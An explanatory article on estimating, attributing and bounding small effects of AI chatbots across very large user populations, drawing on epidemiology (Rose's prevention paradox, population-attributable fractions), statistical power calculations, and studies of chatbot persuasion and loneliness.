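# Small effects of AI systems across millions of users: how they can be measured, attributed and bounded

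## What is a small effect, and why can it matter when millions of people are exposed?

An effect is small when the change it makes is slight compared with the differences that already exist between people or the risks they already face. Chatbots may have small effects on their users' beliefs, mistakes and choices. Such an effect would rarely be visible in a single conversation, and a study of a few thousand users could easily miss it. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so an effect too small for any study to detect may still change a great many lives.

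The per-interaction effect is the average change that one use of an AI system causes in an outcome. The aggregate effect is the total change in that outcome across a whole population over a stated period. Experiments mostly measure something close to the per-interaction effect, but the public and regulators mostly want to know the aggregate effect.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that discussion of AI safety focuses on catastrophes and neglects harms that build up through ordinary use. They argue that modest effects can become serious when they persist, reinforce one another or reach large populations. Such harms are easy to overlook, they say, because an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow shift in someone's confidence or willingness to hear other views leaves no comparable trace. They offer this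 as a reason to investigate, and say that the similarity to social media does not prove that repeated AI use does harm.

### Three kinds of small effect

A conversation with an AI model can shift a person's opinions. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 people in the United States and had each talk to one of six widely used models. Three quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, individual answers had moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about US politics and 1.30 points for questions about how chatbots should behave.

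Those two numbers measure how far people moved in either direction, so they don't give the effect of the chat on their own. If one person moves up a point and another moves down a point, the average movement is one point even though the group's average answer hasn't changed. People also give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, whatever they did in between. The travel group shows how much of this movement to expect, and the policy group moved significantly more.

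A chatbot can also give wrong answers at a low rate. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer side of ChatGPT at OpenAI, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in an interview headed *OpenAI* that the chatbot handles roughly one fifth as many search-like queries as Google, including queries about health and finance. Suppose, for illustration, that one health answer in 10,000 contains a harmful error. Somebody who asked one health question a day would meet such an error about once in 27 years, but a hundred million health questions a week would produce 10,000 errors a week. An error causes injury only if the user believes it, acts on it, and would not have gone equally wrong with another source.

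The third kind is the nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves all of them open. An assistant that always lists one hotel first nudges users towards it. The best-known measurements come from older media. *Tu crois que c'est vrai* (2025), a French study of how people react to false news, summarises two of them in a table. Bond and colleagues ran an experiment with 61 million people on the day of the 2010 US elections. A message encouraging people to vote produced 2.08% more reports of having voted when it carried social cues than when it did not. Martin and Yurukoglu used a channel's place in the cable listings to estimate how viewing affects votes. They found that an extra 2.5 minutes a week of Fox News raised the Republican presidential candidate's vote share by 0.3 points.

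### How researchers express a difference

Each of these effects is measured against a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the exposure. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a chat at the same moment, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who receives the exposure, so the groups are alike on average in every other respect, and a difference too large to be luck must come from the exposure.

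An AI system can look helpful or harmful depending on what the comparison group does. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, Ben Tappin describes an experiment on loneliness in which participants spent 15 minutes talking to the language model GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the other two. The model therefore helped relative to YouTube but made no clear difference relative to a stranger. It might look harmful compared with an evening with friends, which the study did not test. Tappin argues that for questions about society, the right comparison is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. That is hard to find out and may differ a good deal between users.

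Studies often measure outcomes on different scales, so comparing their effects requires a common unit. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average; it is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD. If opinions on a 0–10 scale have an SD of 2.5 points and a chat raises the average by 0.25 points, d is 0.1.

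An effect of d = 0.01, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations (SD), can change many people's answers when millions are exposed. Suppose that opinions on a yes-or-no question follow a normal curve and that the average person is exactly undecided. The height of the curve at its centre is about 0.4, so a shift of 0.01 SD moves about 0.4% of people (0.4 × 0.01) from one answer to the other. Among 100 million people, that is 400,000 changed answers. The number would be much lower on a question where nearly everyone already agreed.

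For an outcome that either happens or does not, such as a hospital admission, researchers compare risks. A group's risk is the share of its members who have the outcome in a stated period. The risk difference is the exposed group's risk minus the unexposed group's, and the relative risk (RR) is the exposed group's risk divided by the unexposed group's. If 10 in 100,000 people would have the outcome without the exposure and 11 in 100,000 have it with the exposure, the risk difference is 1 in 100,000 and the RR is 1.1. If the figures are 1 and 2 instead, the RR is 2, which makes a far more alarming headline, but the risk difference is still 1 additional person harmed per 100,000.

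Confusing a percentage-point change with a relative change can make a total badly wrong. If 18% of the people who saw the voting message without social cues reported voting, a rise of 2.08 percentage points would mean 20,800 more reports per million people, while a rise of 2.08% relative to the 18% would mean about 3,700.

Any estimate from a sample also depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of many repeated studies. If the interval is wide and includes zero, the true effect could be zero or substantial.

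### From one use to a whole population

The simplest way from the individual to the population is a multiplication:

aggregate effect = people exposed × exposures each × effect per exposure

ChatGPT is the largest convenient example of how many people an AI system can reach. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, tied the number to ChatGPT itself on stage that day. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that the figure, which is OpenAI's own count, was still above 1.2 billion at a press briefing on 2 December.

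Now suppose that a year of ordinary use causes one extra bad outcome per 100,000 users. If the year counts as one exposure, 1.2 billion users × 1 exposure × 1/100,000 gives 12,000 extra cases a year. The effect must be measured per exposure, so if each week counts as an exposure, the calculation uses 52 exposures and an effect of about one in 5.2 million per week, which gives the same total.

Suppose researchers tested for the same risk in a trial, with 10,000 people using the chatbot for a year and another 10,000 not using it. The expected number of extra cases among the users is 10,000 × 1/100,000, which is 0.1. The researchers would have to run the trial ten times to expect even one extra case, and they could not distinguish it from the cases that occur anyway. They could therefore run a trial that was large and careful by the standards of the field and honestly report no difference, while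 the chatbot harmed 12,000 people a year.

Multiplying an estimated effect by the number of users multiplies its uncertainty too. Suppose that the outcome affects 10 people in 100,000 in an ordinary year, and that a far larger trial, with 225,000 people in each group, found an extra risk of exactly 1 in 100,000. Its 95% confidence interval would still run from about 5 fewer cases per 100,000 to about 7 more. For 1.2 billion users, that is a range from about 60,000 fewer cases a year to about 84,000 more.

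The number of people exposed needs as much scrutiny as the size of the effect. Fry told Kantrowitz that weekly users had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. At the assumed risk, that growth would add 2,000 cases a year without any change in the chatbot. The user count can also overstate exposure, because not every user encounters everything a chatbot can do. Tappin points out that attention is scarce in mass persuasion, and that few people want a five- or ten-minute conversation about politics with a machine, even if it would shift their views. If one weekly user in a hundred ever had such a conversation, the relevant population would be 12 million, not 1.2 billion.

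### One total, two situations

An average does not show how an effect is distributed. Suppose chatbot use lowers well-being by an average of 0.0005 points on a 100-point scale across 1.2 billion users, a total loss of 600,000 points. The average and the total would be the same whether every user lost 0.0005 points or 12,000 users lost 50 points each and the rest lost nothing.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behavior, names a teenager's suicide, a professional's short-term psychosis and users becoming slightly more isolated from their families as harms to which chatbot output might contribute. The suicide and psychosis are concentrated harms, which are severe but affect very few people, while the slight isolation is a diffuse harm, which is small for each person but affects a great many.

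No trial of realistic size would detect the 600,000-point loss, whether it is spread across everyone or concentrated in a few people. But families and doctors notice when someone loses 50 points, and may ask what happened, whereas a person who loses 0.0005 points never finds out. A general change to the product suits a harm that everyone bears, while a concentrated harm calls for finding and protecting the few people affected. Adding up the points also assumes that 100,000 people losing 0.0005 points each is as bad as one person losing 50, which is a moral judgement many people would reject.

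The risk of a severe outcome can be spread evenly across users or concentrated in a smaller group. The 12,000 cases could come from every user facing a 1 in 100,000 chance, or from 1.2 million vulnerable users each facing a 1 in 100 chance.

### What the product assumes

The product is only a first estimate, and it relies on three assumptions that are often false.

Multiplying a small effect by the number of users assumes that the effect is causal. Li and colleagues describe a user who grows more isolated while relying on an assistant. The assistant may contribute to the isolation, the isolation may drive the use, or both. If researchers had found only that heavy users are lonelier, multiplying that gap by the number of users would estimate an effect the chatbot may not have had.

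The total is calculated as if the effect lasted for the whole period. Hewitt and colleagues measured opinions before and after a single conversation. If most of the shift fades within a week, 52 weekly chats would not add up to 52 times the shift, though the sum could be larger if each chat builds on the one before.

It also assumes that one person's chats don't affect anyone else. Tappin gives an example where this fails. Once nearly everyone has a chatbot, the friend a lonely person would have called may be busy talking to one. The total effect can then be larger or smaller than the individual effects suggest, and what would have happened to the lonely person without a chatbot has also changed.

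Small effects can also be beneficial, so a total has to subtract the harms from the benefits. Tappin describes two experiments, on US crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people who explored the subject with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did not explore it, and did about as well as people who searched the internet. Hewitt and colleagues found that the opinion shifts in their experiment tended to go the same way as shifts in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue with balanced materials and access to experts. They read this as a sign of broadly desirable influence. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it essentially unchanged.

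For a single outcome, a randomised experiment measures only the net effect, which is the difference between the groups. If chatbots caused 12,000 cases of some illness a year and prevented 20,000 others, a perfect experiment would find a benefit of 8,000 fewer cases, but it would not show that chatbots had made 12,000 people ill.

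## How do epidemiologists count the harm from a small risk spread over many people?

Epidemiologists studied small risks spread over many people long before chatbots existed, in their work on diet, blood pressure and water supplies. Geoffrey Rose (1985) argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that they were trying to answer two different questions, why a particular person gets a disease and why a population has so much of it.

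Rose illustrated this by comparing the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. In both groups some men had higher readings than others, and Rose thought the reasons might be much the same in each, mainly genetic. But high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads, because the whole range of readings was higher in London. A researcher could therefore explain why one civil servant had a higher reading than another without knowing why high blood pressure was so common in London.

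Suppose a chatbot makes all its users slightly more likely to believe a false claim about a vaccine. A study comparing believers with non-believers might find that the believers already distrusted doctors. That would help to explain who believes the claim, but not why the belief has become more common.

### A cause that everybody shares

Rose asked what researchers would conclude if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Lung cancer patients and the healthy people in the comparison group would all be smokers, so smoking could not explain the difference between them. The researchers would decide that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Rose said that in one sense they would be right, because when everyone smokes the same amount, only people's susceptibility determines who gets cancer. But they would have missed that smoking was the reason lung cancer was so common.

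His real example was soft water, which contains few dissolved minerals and may raise deaths from heart disease. Researchers found no relation between soft water and these deaths within Scotland, where everyone's water was soft. Across the whole UK, where the water varies much more, towns with softer water had higher death rates. The correlation between water hardness and death rates was −0.67, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. This comparison cannot prove that the water was responsible, since the towns may differ in other ways, but a study of Scotland alone would have given no reason to suspect it.

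Chatbot use could become nearly universal. Suppose that 99% of adults use chatbots and that using them raises the risk of some illness by 4% (a relative risk, or RR, of 1.04). Non-users would then be 1% of the population and about 0.96% of the people who fall ill. Researchers comparing 10,000 people who had the illness with 10,000 who did not would expect about 96 non-users in the first group and 100 in the second. Chance alone would often make those counts differ by 10 or 15. The few people who still avoided chatbots would probably differ from users in other ways, such as age or income.

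Researchers could compare heavy users with light users, but people choose how much they use a chatbot, and that choice may depend on the same problems the researchers are studying. The comparison would also miss any harm that depends little on the amount of use. Rose advised looking for differences between populations, or for changes within one population over time. Such comparisons are easier while some countries, schools or workplaces still do not use the technology.

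### Many people at a small risk

Rose used figures on Down's syndrome to show that a low-risk group can produce most of the cases.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Risk per 1,000 births | Share of Down's syndrome births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 30–34 | 16% | 1.3 | 20% |
| 35–39 | 5% | 3.7 | 16% |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 13.1 | 11% |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 34.6 | 2% |

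Mothers aged 40 and over faced about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30, on average. But there were 78 times as many mothers under 30, so the younger group had about four times as many affected babies (51% of the total, compared with 13%). These shares would be different in a country where women have children later.

As a result, a measure that greatly benefits a population may do very little for each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Seat belts are one of his examples, since nearly everyone who wears one on a given journey would have arrived safely without it. Other writers use the same name for the pattern in the table, where most cases come from people at low or moderate risk.

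Suppose a change to a chatbot removed the yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 in the earlier example and so prevented all 12,000 cases. In any one year, 99,999 of every 100,000 users would gain nothing from it. Users would have little reason to ask for the change and would probably not notice it.

Despite the paradox, people at high risk can account for most cases. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a comparison of measures against smoking, points out that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases arise in it. The group's share of cases depends on its size and how much higher its risk is. If one chatbot user in 1,000 were especially vulnerable, those users would account for more cases than all the others only if their risk were about 1,000 times as high, which is conceivable for harms that concentrate in a few users.

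A measure applied to everyone can also do more harm than good, because when each person gains very little, a rare side effect can outweigh the gain. Rose cited a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about 1 person in 1,000 a year. Rose was therefore willing to presume that removing a harmful exposure, such as cigarette smoke, was safe, but he wanted the promoters of anything new, such as a drug, to prove its safety. By that standard, a company would need stronger evidence to add a mental health warning to every conversation than to remove a bias from its chatbot.

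### The population-attributable fraction

The population-attributable fraction (PAF) is the share of all cases in a population that would not occur without the exposure, assuming the exposure causes them. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual formula to Morton Levin, who introduced it in 1953 to estimate how much lung cancer was due to smoking.

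Let r be the risk among unexposed people and p the share of the population with the exposure. Exposed people then have a risk of r × RR, and the average risk in the whole population is

(1 − p) × r + p × r × RR = r × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

If nobody had the exposure, the average risk would be r. The exposure therefore adds r × p(RR − 1). Dividing this by the average risk gives the fraction, and r cancels out:

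PAF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Suppose that an illness has a million cases a year, that half the population uses chatbots, and that using them raises the risk by 4%. Then p is 0.5, RR is 1.04, and the PAF is 0.02/1.02, or 1.96%, so chatbots would cause about 19,600 of the million cases. Now suppose that 1% of the population has some other exposure that doubles the risk. The PAF is 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%, which is about 9,900 cases. The second exposure causes about half as many cases as chatbots, even though it raises each exposed person's risk far more.

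Among exposed people who fall ill, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk. This share is 50% when the exposure doubles the risk but only 3.8% when the RR is 1.04, so an exposure that slightly raises risk can cause many cases across a population and still be unlikely to have caused a particular patient's illness. Some courts use this fraction in deciding whether an exposure probably caused a claimant's illness.

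Harm from chatbots becomes harder to measure when nearly everyone uses them. If chatbot use rose from 50% of the population to 99%, with the RR still at 1.04, the PAF would rise from 1.96% to 3.8%. Chatbots would cause nearly twice as many cases, but researchers would have hardly any non-users left for comparison.

### Common errors

The most serious error is to put a number that does not measure a causal effect into the formula. A confounder is something that affects both the exposure and the outcome, and so makes them look related. Suppose that loneliness doubles the risk of an illness, and that 14.4% of chatbot users are lonely but only 10% of non-users are. Users would then have 1.04 times the risk of non-users even if chatbots had no effect, in which case chatbots would have caused none of the 19,600 cases. A modest confounder is enough to produce an RR this close to 1.

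Researchers can adjust the RR for confounders they have measured. But Levin's formula is generally wrong when they put an adjusted RR into it, because exposed people may have had a higher risk to begin with. Olli Miettinen's version of the formula avoids the problem by using p_c, the share of cases that had the exposure:

PAF = p_c × (RR − 1) / RR

Ferguson and colleagues show the difference with an invented population. Among 1,000 people, 800 are physically active and 200 are not. High blood pressure affects 300 of the active people and 150 of the inactive ones. It raises the risk of disease from 10% to 15% in the active group and from 20% to 30% in the inactive group, so the adjusted RR is 1.5 in both. Of the 150 cases of disease, 90 are in people with high blood pressure. Without high blood pressure there would be 30 fewer cases, so the true PAF is 20%. Miettinen's formula gives 0.6 ×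 0.5/1.5, which is also 20%. Levin's formula gives 18.4% with the adjusted RR and 27% with the unadjusted RR of 1.83.

Ferguson and colleagues consider the error from using an adjusted RR in Levin's formula minor beside other problems, such as studies that define the exposure differently. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, are more worried and cite simulations that found errors of around 20%. Miettinen's formula can also give the wrong PAF if the RR differs between groups. When Ferguson and colleagues raised the RR among inactive people to 3, the true PAF was 38.5%, but the formula gave 34.6% with the RR for the whole population. The correct input was the RR among people with high blood pressure. An average RR for chatbots could mislead in the same way if the most vulnerable people were also the most likely to use them.

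Population attributable fractions (PAFs) for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that a heart attack attributable to high blood pressure is often also attributable to high cholesterol, because preventing either would have prevented it. Adding the PAFs for the two causes counts that heart attack twice. If every case needed both causes, each would have a PAF of 100%, and the total would be 200%. Similarly, if someone believes a rumour only after seeing it on social media and having a chatbot confirm it, researchers could attribute the belief fully to either.

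Levin's formula can also give totals that are too high when nobody has more than one exposure. In an example from Erren and Morfeld, 20% of a population has exposure A, with an RR of 2, and a different 30% has exposure B, with an RR of 3. The formula attributes 16.7% of cases to A and 37.5% to B, a total of 54.2%, but together they account for only 44.4%. The formula for A is valid only if everyone without A has the baseline risk, and here many of them have the higher risk from B. If A and B were rival chatbots, a separate calculation for each one would overstate their combined harm. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a method that divides cases among combinations of causes so that the shares add up to 100%.

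People also read a PAF as a forecast of what would happen if a government or company removed the exposure. Levine argues that this makes sense only if someone can name a measure that would lower exposed people's risk to that of unexposed people and change nothing else. Diet changes and liposuction could both reduce obesity, for example, but they would have different effects on deaths. Erren and Morfeld make a similar objection to estimates of the cancers caused by shift work, since no society is about to stop using it. People who lost their chatbot would turn to something else, and if that alternative carried half the extra risk, removing the chatbot would prevent about 9,800 cases, not 19,600.

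A PAF can also be large because the exposure is defined broadly. Levine gives the extreme example of calling being over 15 a risk factor for breast cancer, which would give a PAF of 100% but be uninformative. A study that counted every product containing some AI as exposure could have a similar problem. Counts of excess deaths can also mislead. Everybody dies once, as Erren and Morfeld point out, so a harmful exposure can only make deaths happen earlier, and the number of excess deaths doesn't show whether people lost a week or 30 years.

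### Shifting the whole curve

The population attributable fraction (PAF) is designed for outcomes that a person either has or does not have, such as a disease. Loneliness, anxiety and confidence in a false claim vary by degree, so epidemiologists can instead ask how a small shift in everyone's score changes the number of people with extreme scores.

If scores follow a normal curve, 2.28% of people are more than 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.05 SD, the old cut-off is only 1.95 SD above the new average, and 2.56% of people are beyond it. In a population of a million, that is about 2,800 more people, an increase of about an eighth. The proportional increase is larger at higher cut-offs. The share of people above a cut-off of 3 SD rises from 0.135% to 0.159%, an increase of more than a sixth.

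Rose made a similar calculation with data from the Framingham Study, a long-running study of heart disease in Massachusetts. He estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure. *Public mental health from an international perspective*, a German review, describes his work on alcohol, in which a drop of only 15 ml a week in average drinking went with a substantial fall in problem drinking. This does not prove that lowering the average would reduce problem drinking, because both may depend on something else, such as local customs.

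The calculation assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, including people who already have extreme scores. If chatbots made only moderately lonely people a little lonelier, the number of severely lonely people might not change at all. Each of the extra 2,800 people has also moved by only 0.05 SD, for example from just below a cut-off on a questionnaire to just above it. The increase matters much more if crossing the cut-off leads to something real, such as a suicide attempt, than if the cut-off is only a convention.

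### Criticisms of the population strategy

Rose described two approaches to prevention. The high-risk strategy is to find the people most likely to fall ill and protect them, while the population strategy is to reduce everyone's exposure or risk. He thought many diseases would need both, but finding and controlling the causes of a population's rate of disease should come first.

One objection is that doctors have become better at finding the people at highest risk. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006) note in *Revisiting Rose* that doctors in Rose's time typically prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs to anyone whose cholesterol was above a threshold. Doctors now estimate each patient's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other factors, so Manuel and colleagues argue that researchers should test Rose's claim again. According to Jackson, Lynch and Harper (2006) in *Preventing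 coronary heart disease*, Manuel and colleagues assumed in their own comparison that a population strategy would lower cholesterol by 2% and coronary deaths by 2.7%, and a more ambitious policy would have looked better.

Rose had already given a reason to doubt that prediction would be enough. In a British study of heart disease, 2% of the men had both early signs of the disease and other risk factors, and 22% of those men had a heart attack within five years. But they accounted for only 12% of all the heart attacks, so protecting them perfectly would have left the other 88%. Better prediction weakens this argument but doesn't eliminate it. *Assessing population (baseline) risk is a cornerstone of population health planning* (Manuel and Rosella, 2010) defends risk calculations as a tool for planning across whole populations, which suggests that the two strategies can use the same information.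 A chatbot company that wanted to protect only its most vulnerable users would also have to predict who they were, probably from much less information than a doctor has.

A second criticism, made by Frohlich and Potvin (2008) in *The Inequality Paradox*, is that measures aimed at a whole population can widen gaps in health, because people differ in their ability to use what the measures offer. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* defends population measures that work through law and regulation, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats and Finland's halving of the salt in processed food. These measures work without requiring each person to change their habits. The objection therefore seems stronger against advice than against changes to the product. A leaflet on checking a chatbot's answers would mostly help confident readers, while a more accurate chatbot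 would help everyone who used it.

Other critics reject the strategy on principle. According to a student's summary in UMass Boston's *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, Bruce Charlton argued in 1995 that no direct evidence supported Rose's distinction between the causes of cases and the causes of rates, and that his approach would give governments too large a role in people's lives. Rose did have evidence that populations differ for reasons that comparisons between individuals miss, such as the tendency of migrants to acquire the disease rates of their new country. This evidence does not address the worry about government power or show that a particular policy would work.

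In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose, then complained that the police had fined a friend for driving just over 80 miles an hour instead of chasing reckless young drivers. By the epidemiologist's own argument, many drivers going slightly too fast might cause more harm than a few going far too fast. John thinks the complaint was more than a slip in logic, because people have moral reasons both to help those in the greatest danger and to do the most good overall, and sometimes they cannot do both. A chatbot company could face the same choice between a tiny improvement for a billion users and intensive protection for a few thousand. Estimating how many cases each option would prevent would help the company choose, but it would still have to decide how much extra weight to give the people most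 at risk.

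## How large must a study be to detect a very small effect?

Both the simple product and the population-attributable fraction need an estimate of how much the exposure changes each person's outcome. Estimating a tiny change takes a very large study, because the required number of participants grows with the square of the precision. Detecting an effect one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people.

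### Comparing two averages

Suppose researchers randomly assign n people to use a chatbot and another n not to, then compare the two groups' average scores on a loneliness questionnaire. If they repeated the trial many times with new participants, the difference between the averages would vary slightly. The standard error measures this variation, and for two equal groups it is SD × √(2/n), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores. Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of participants only halves the standard error.

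Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When there is no real effect, chance produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and the usual target is 80%. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give a power of only about 50%, since half of the repeated trials would land below the threshold. About 80% of a normal curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. If d is the effect in standard deviations,

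d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A two-group trial with 80% power at the two-sided 5% significance level needs about 15.7/d² people in each group, where d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). That is 63 people per group for d = 0.5, 1,570 for d = 0.1 and 157,000 for d = 0.01. For 90% power, 15.7 rises to 21. A shift of 0.01 SD, which could change 400,000 answers among 100 million people, would thus take a trial of about 314,000 people to detect with 80% power.

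### Rare outcomes

For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error depends on the two groups' risks, p₁ and p₂:

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Take the illness that affects 10 people in 100,000 a year without a chatbot and 11 in 100,000 with one. Researchers would need about 16.5 million people in each group to detect this 10% rise. They would expect 1,650 cases without the chatbot and 1,815 with it, a difference of 165. The standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly its square root, so the standard error of the difference is √(1,650 + 1,815), or about 59. The expected difference is 2.8 times that standard error.

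Detecting the same 10% relative rise in a common outcome, from 10% of people to 11%, takes only about 14,750 people per group. A study of a rare harm is limited by its number of cases, and most of the 33 million participants would not experience the harm. A company with 1.2 billion weekly users has enough people for the larger trial, but it would have to keep 16.5 million of them off its chatbot for a year and then find out who had fallen ill.

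### What happens when a study is too small

A study that is too small usually misses a real effect. If the true effect is d = 0.01 and each group has 10,000 people, the study has only an 11% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. A nonsignificant result is therefore not enough to claim that an effect is negligible. Researchers need an equivalence test against a limit they fix beforehand.

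The trials that do find something are misleading in another way. With 10,000 people per group the standard error is 0.014, so a difference has to exceed 0.028 to be significant. That is nearly three times the true effect, so every significant result must be an exaggeration. In still smaller trials, chance can also push the estimate far enough in the wrong direction to be significant. Applying the normal curve to a true effect of d = 0.01 gives these figures:

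| People per group | Power | Average exaggeration among significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 10 times | 26% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 3.4 times | 3.5% |
| 40,000 | 29% | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 157,000 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, called these mistakes Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors. One of their examples is a study of 2,972 people which found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was statistically significant: if there were no real effect, the probability of a difference at least that large would be 0.015. But other research on the sex of babies suggested that any true difference would be well under one percentage point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant estimate from a study of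 that size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and be 25 times too large on average.

Such an estimate can also lead researchers to make the next study too small, if they plan it around an 8-point difference. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend basing the assumed effect on everything researchers know about the subject from outside the study.

Gelman has since explained, in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), that he would not typically use these calculations himself because he does not want to summarise results by their significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the 2014 paper had urged researchers to make the calculations both before and after collecting data. Gelman's reason suggests a remedy, because the exaggeration comes from singling out significant results. If researchers reported every estimate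 with its confidence interval, the errors would cancel out on average.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

A recent experiment on chatbots had to detect a much smaller effect than its researchers had planned for. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and were willing to abstain for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. They asked the control group to abstain for one day to reduce dropout in that group and to make participants less likely to give the answers they thought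 the researchers wanted.

Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by 0.099 SD (p = 0.028). This group also reported more social support (0.104 SD) and more frequent in-person meetings (0.183 SD). Emotional state, general psychological well-being and working time showed no significant change. In a survey of 442 people two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.164 SD. Its members also said they were using AI less than the control group, although the usage records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference.

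The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, allowing for 20% dropout. The formula gives 174 people per group for an effect that size, and about 250 per group finished, so the plan was reasonable. But a simple comparison would need 1,570 people per group to detect the 0.1 SD effect they found.

The researchers could detect the effect partly because they surveyed each person's loneliness before the experiment and four times during it. If the p-value comes from a two-sided test, it implies a standard error of about 0.045. Comparing only the final scores of the 500 people who finished would have given a standard error of about 0.09. Halving that without the extra surveys would have required about four times as many participants.

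Even so, the estimate is imprecise, with the same figures implying a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a study with this precision would reach significance about one time in five, and its significant estimates would average about 0.11 SD. The published result is therefore about what one would expect whether the true effect was 0.1 or 0.05 SD. Zhao and colleagues also registered emotional state as a separate hypothesis and did not adjust the p-values for testing both. The simplest adjustment, doubling the p-value, would give 0.056 for loneliness. However, the results for social contact and the later survey point in the same direction, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

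Uneven dropout is a more serious worry. In the 14-day group 85.9% of people finished, compared with 74.3% of the control group, probably because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. Random assignment can't keep the groups alike if different kinds of people leave each one. Suppose loneliness fell by 0.39 SD more among the control participants who left than among those who stayed, and the people who left the 14-day group were typical of it. A comparison of those who finished would then show a difference of 0.1 SD (0.257 × 0.39) even if abstaining did nothing. The study's main method assumes that the measured information about people who left is enough to account for how they differed from those who stayed. A second method, which gave more weight to people resembling those who left, produced similar estimates, but neither method can rule out bias from unmeasured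 differences.

Lapses probably biased the estimate in the opposite direction, making it too small. Only 81% of those in the 14-day group who finished had abstained completely, which would tend to make the groups more alike.

The experiment also found that people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from stopping (p = 0.021), while the time they spent with AI each day made no difference. The evidence for these findings is weaker than for the average effect, because comparing the effect between two halves of a sample doubles the standard error. Researchers therefore need four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves as large as the average effect.

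An OpenAI research grant helped pay the participants, though Zhao and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design or analysis. Detecting an effect ten times smaller (d = 0.01) with the same design and precision per person would take about 100,000 participants. At this experiment's rates, their payments alone would come to about $6.5 million.

### How selective publication inflates small effects

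If journals mostly publish significant results, the exaggeration in small studies ends up in the research literature as a whole. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) measured how much this matters for nudges, typically a simpler letter or a reminder to sign up for a savings plan. It compared 26 trials from academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, selected from all the trials that two US government "nudge units" had run.

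| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the desired behaviour | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median effect detectable with 80% power | 6.3 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

A trial that can detect 6.3 points with 80% power has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so an estimate must reach about 4.4 points to be significant. If the true effect were 1.4 points, such a trial would find a significant difference about one time in ten, and each significant estimate would be at least three times the size of the true effect.

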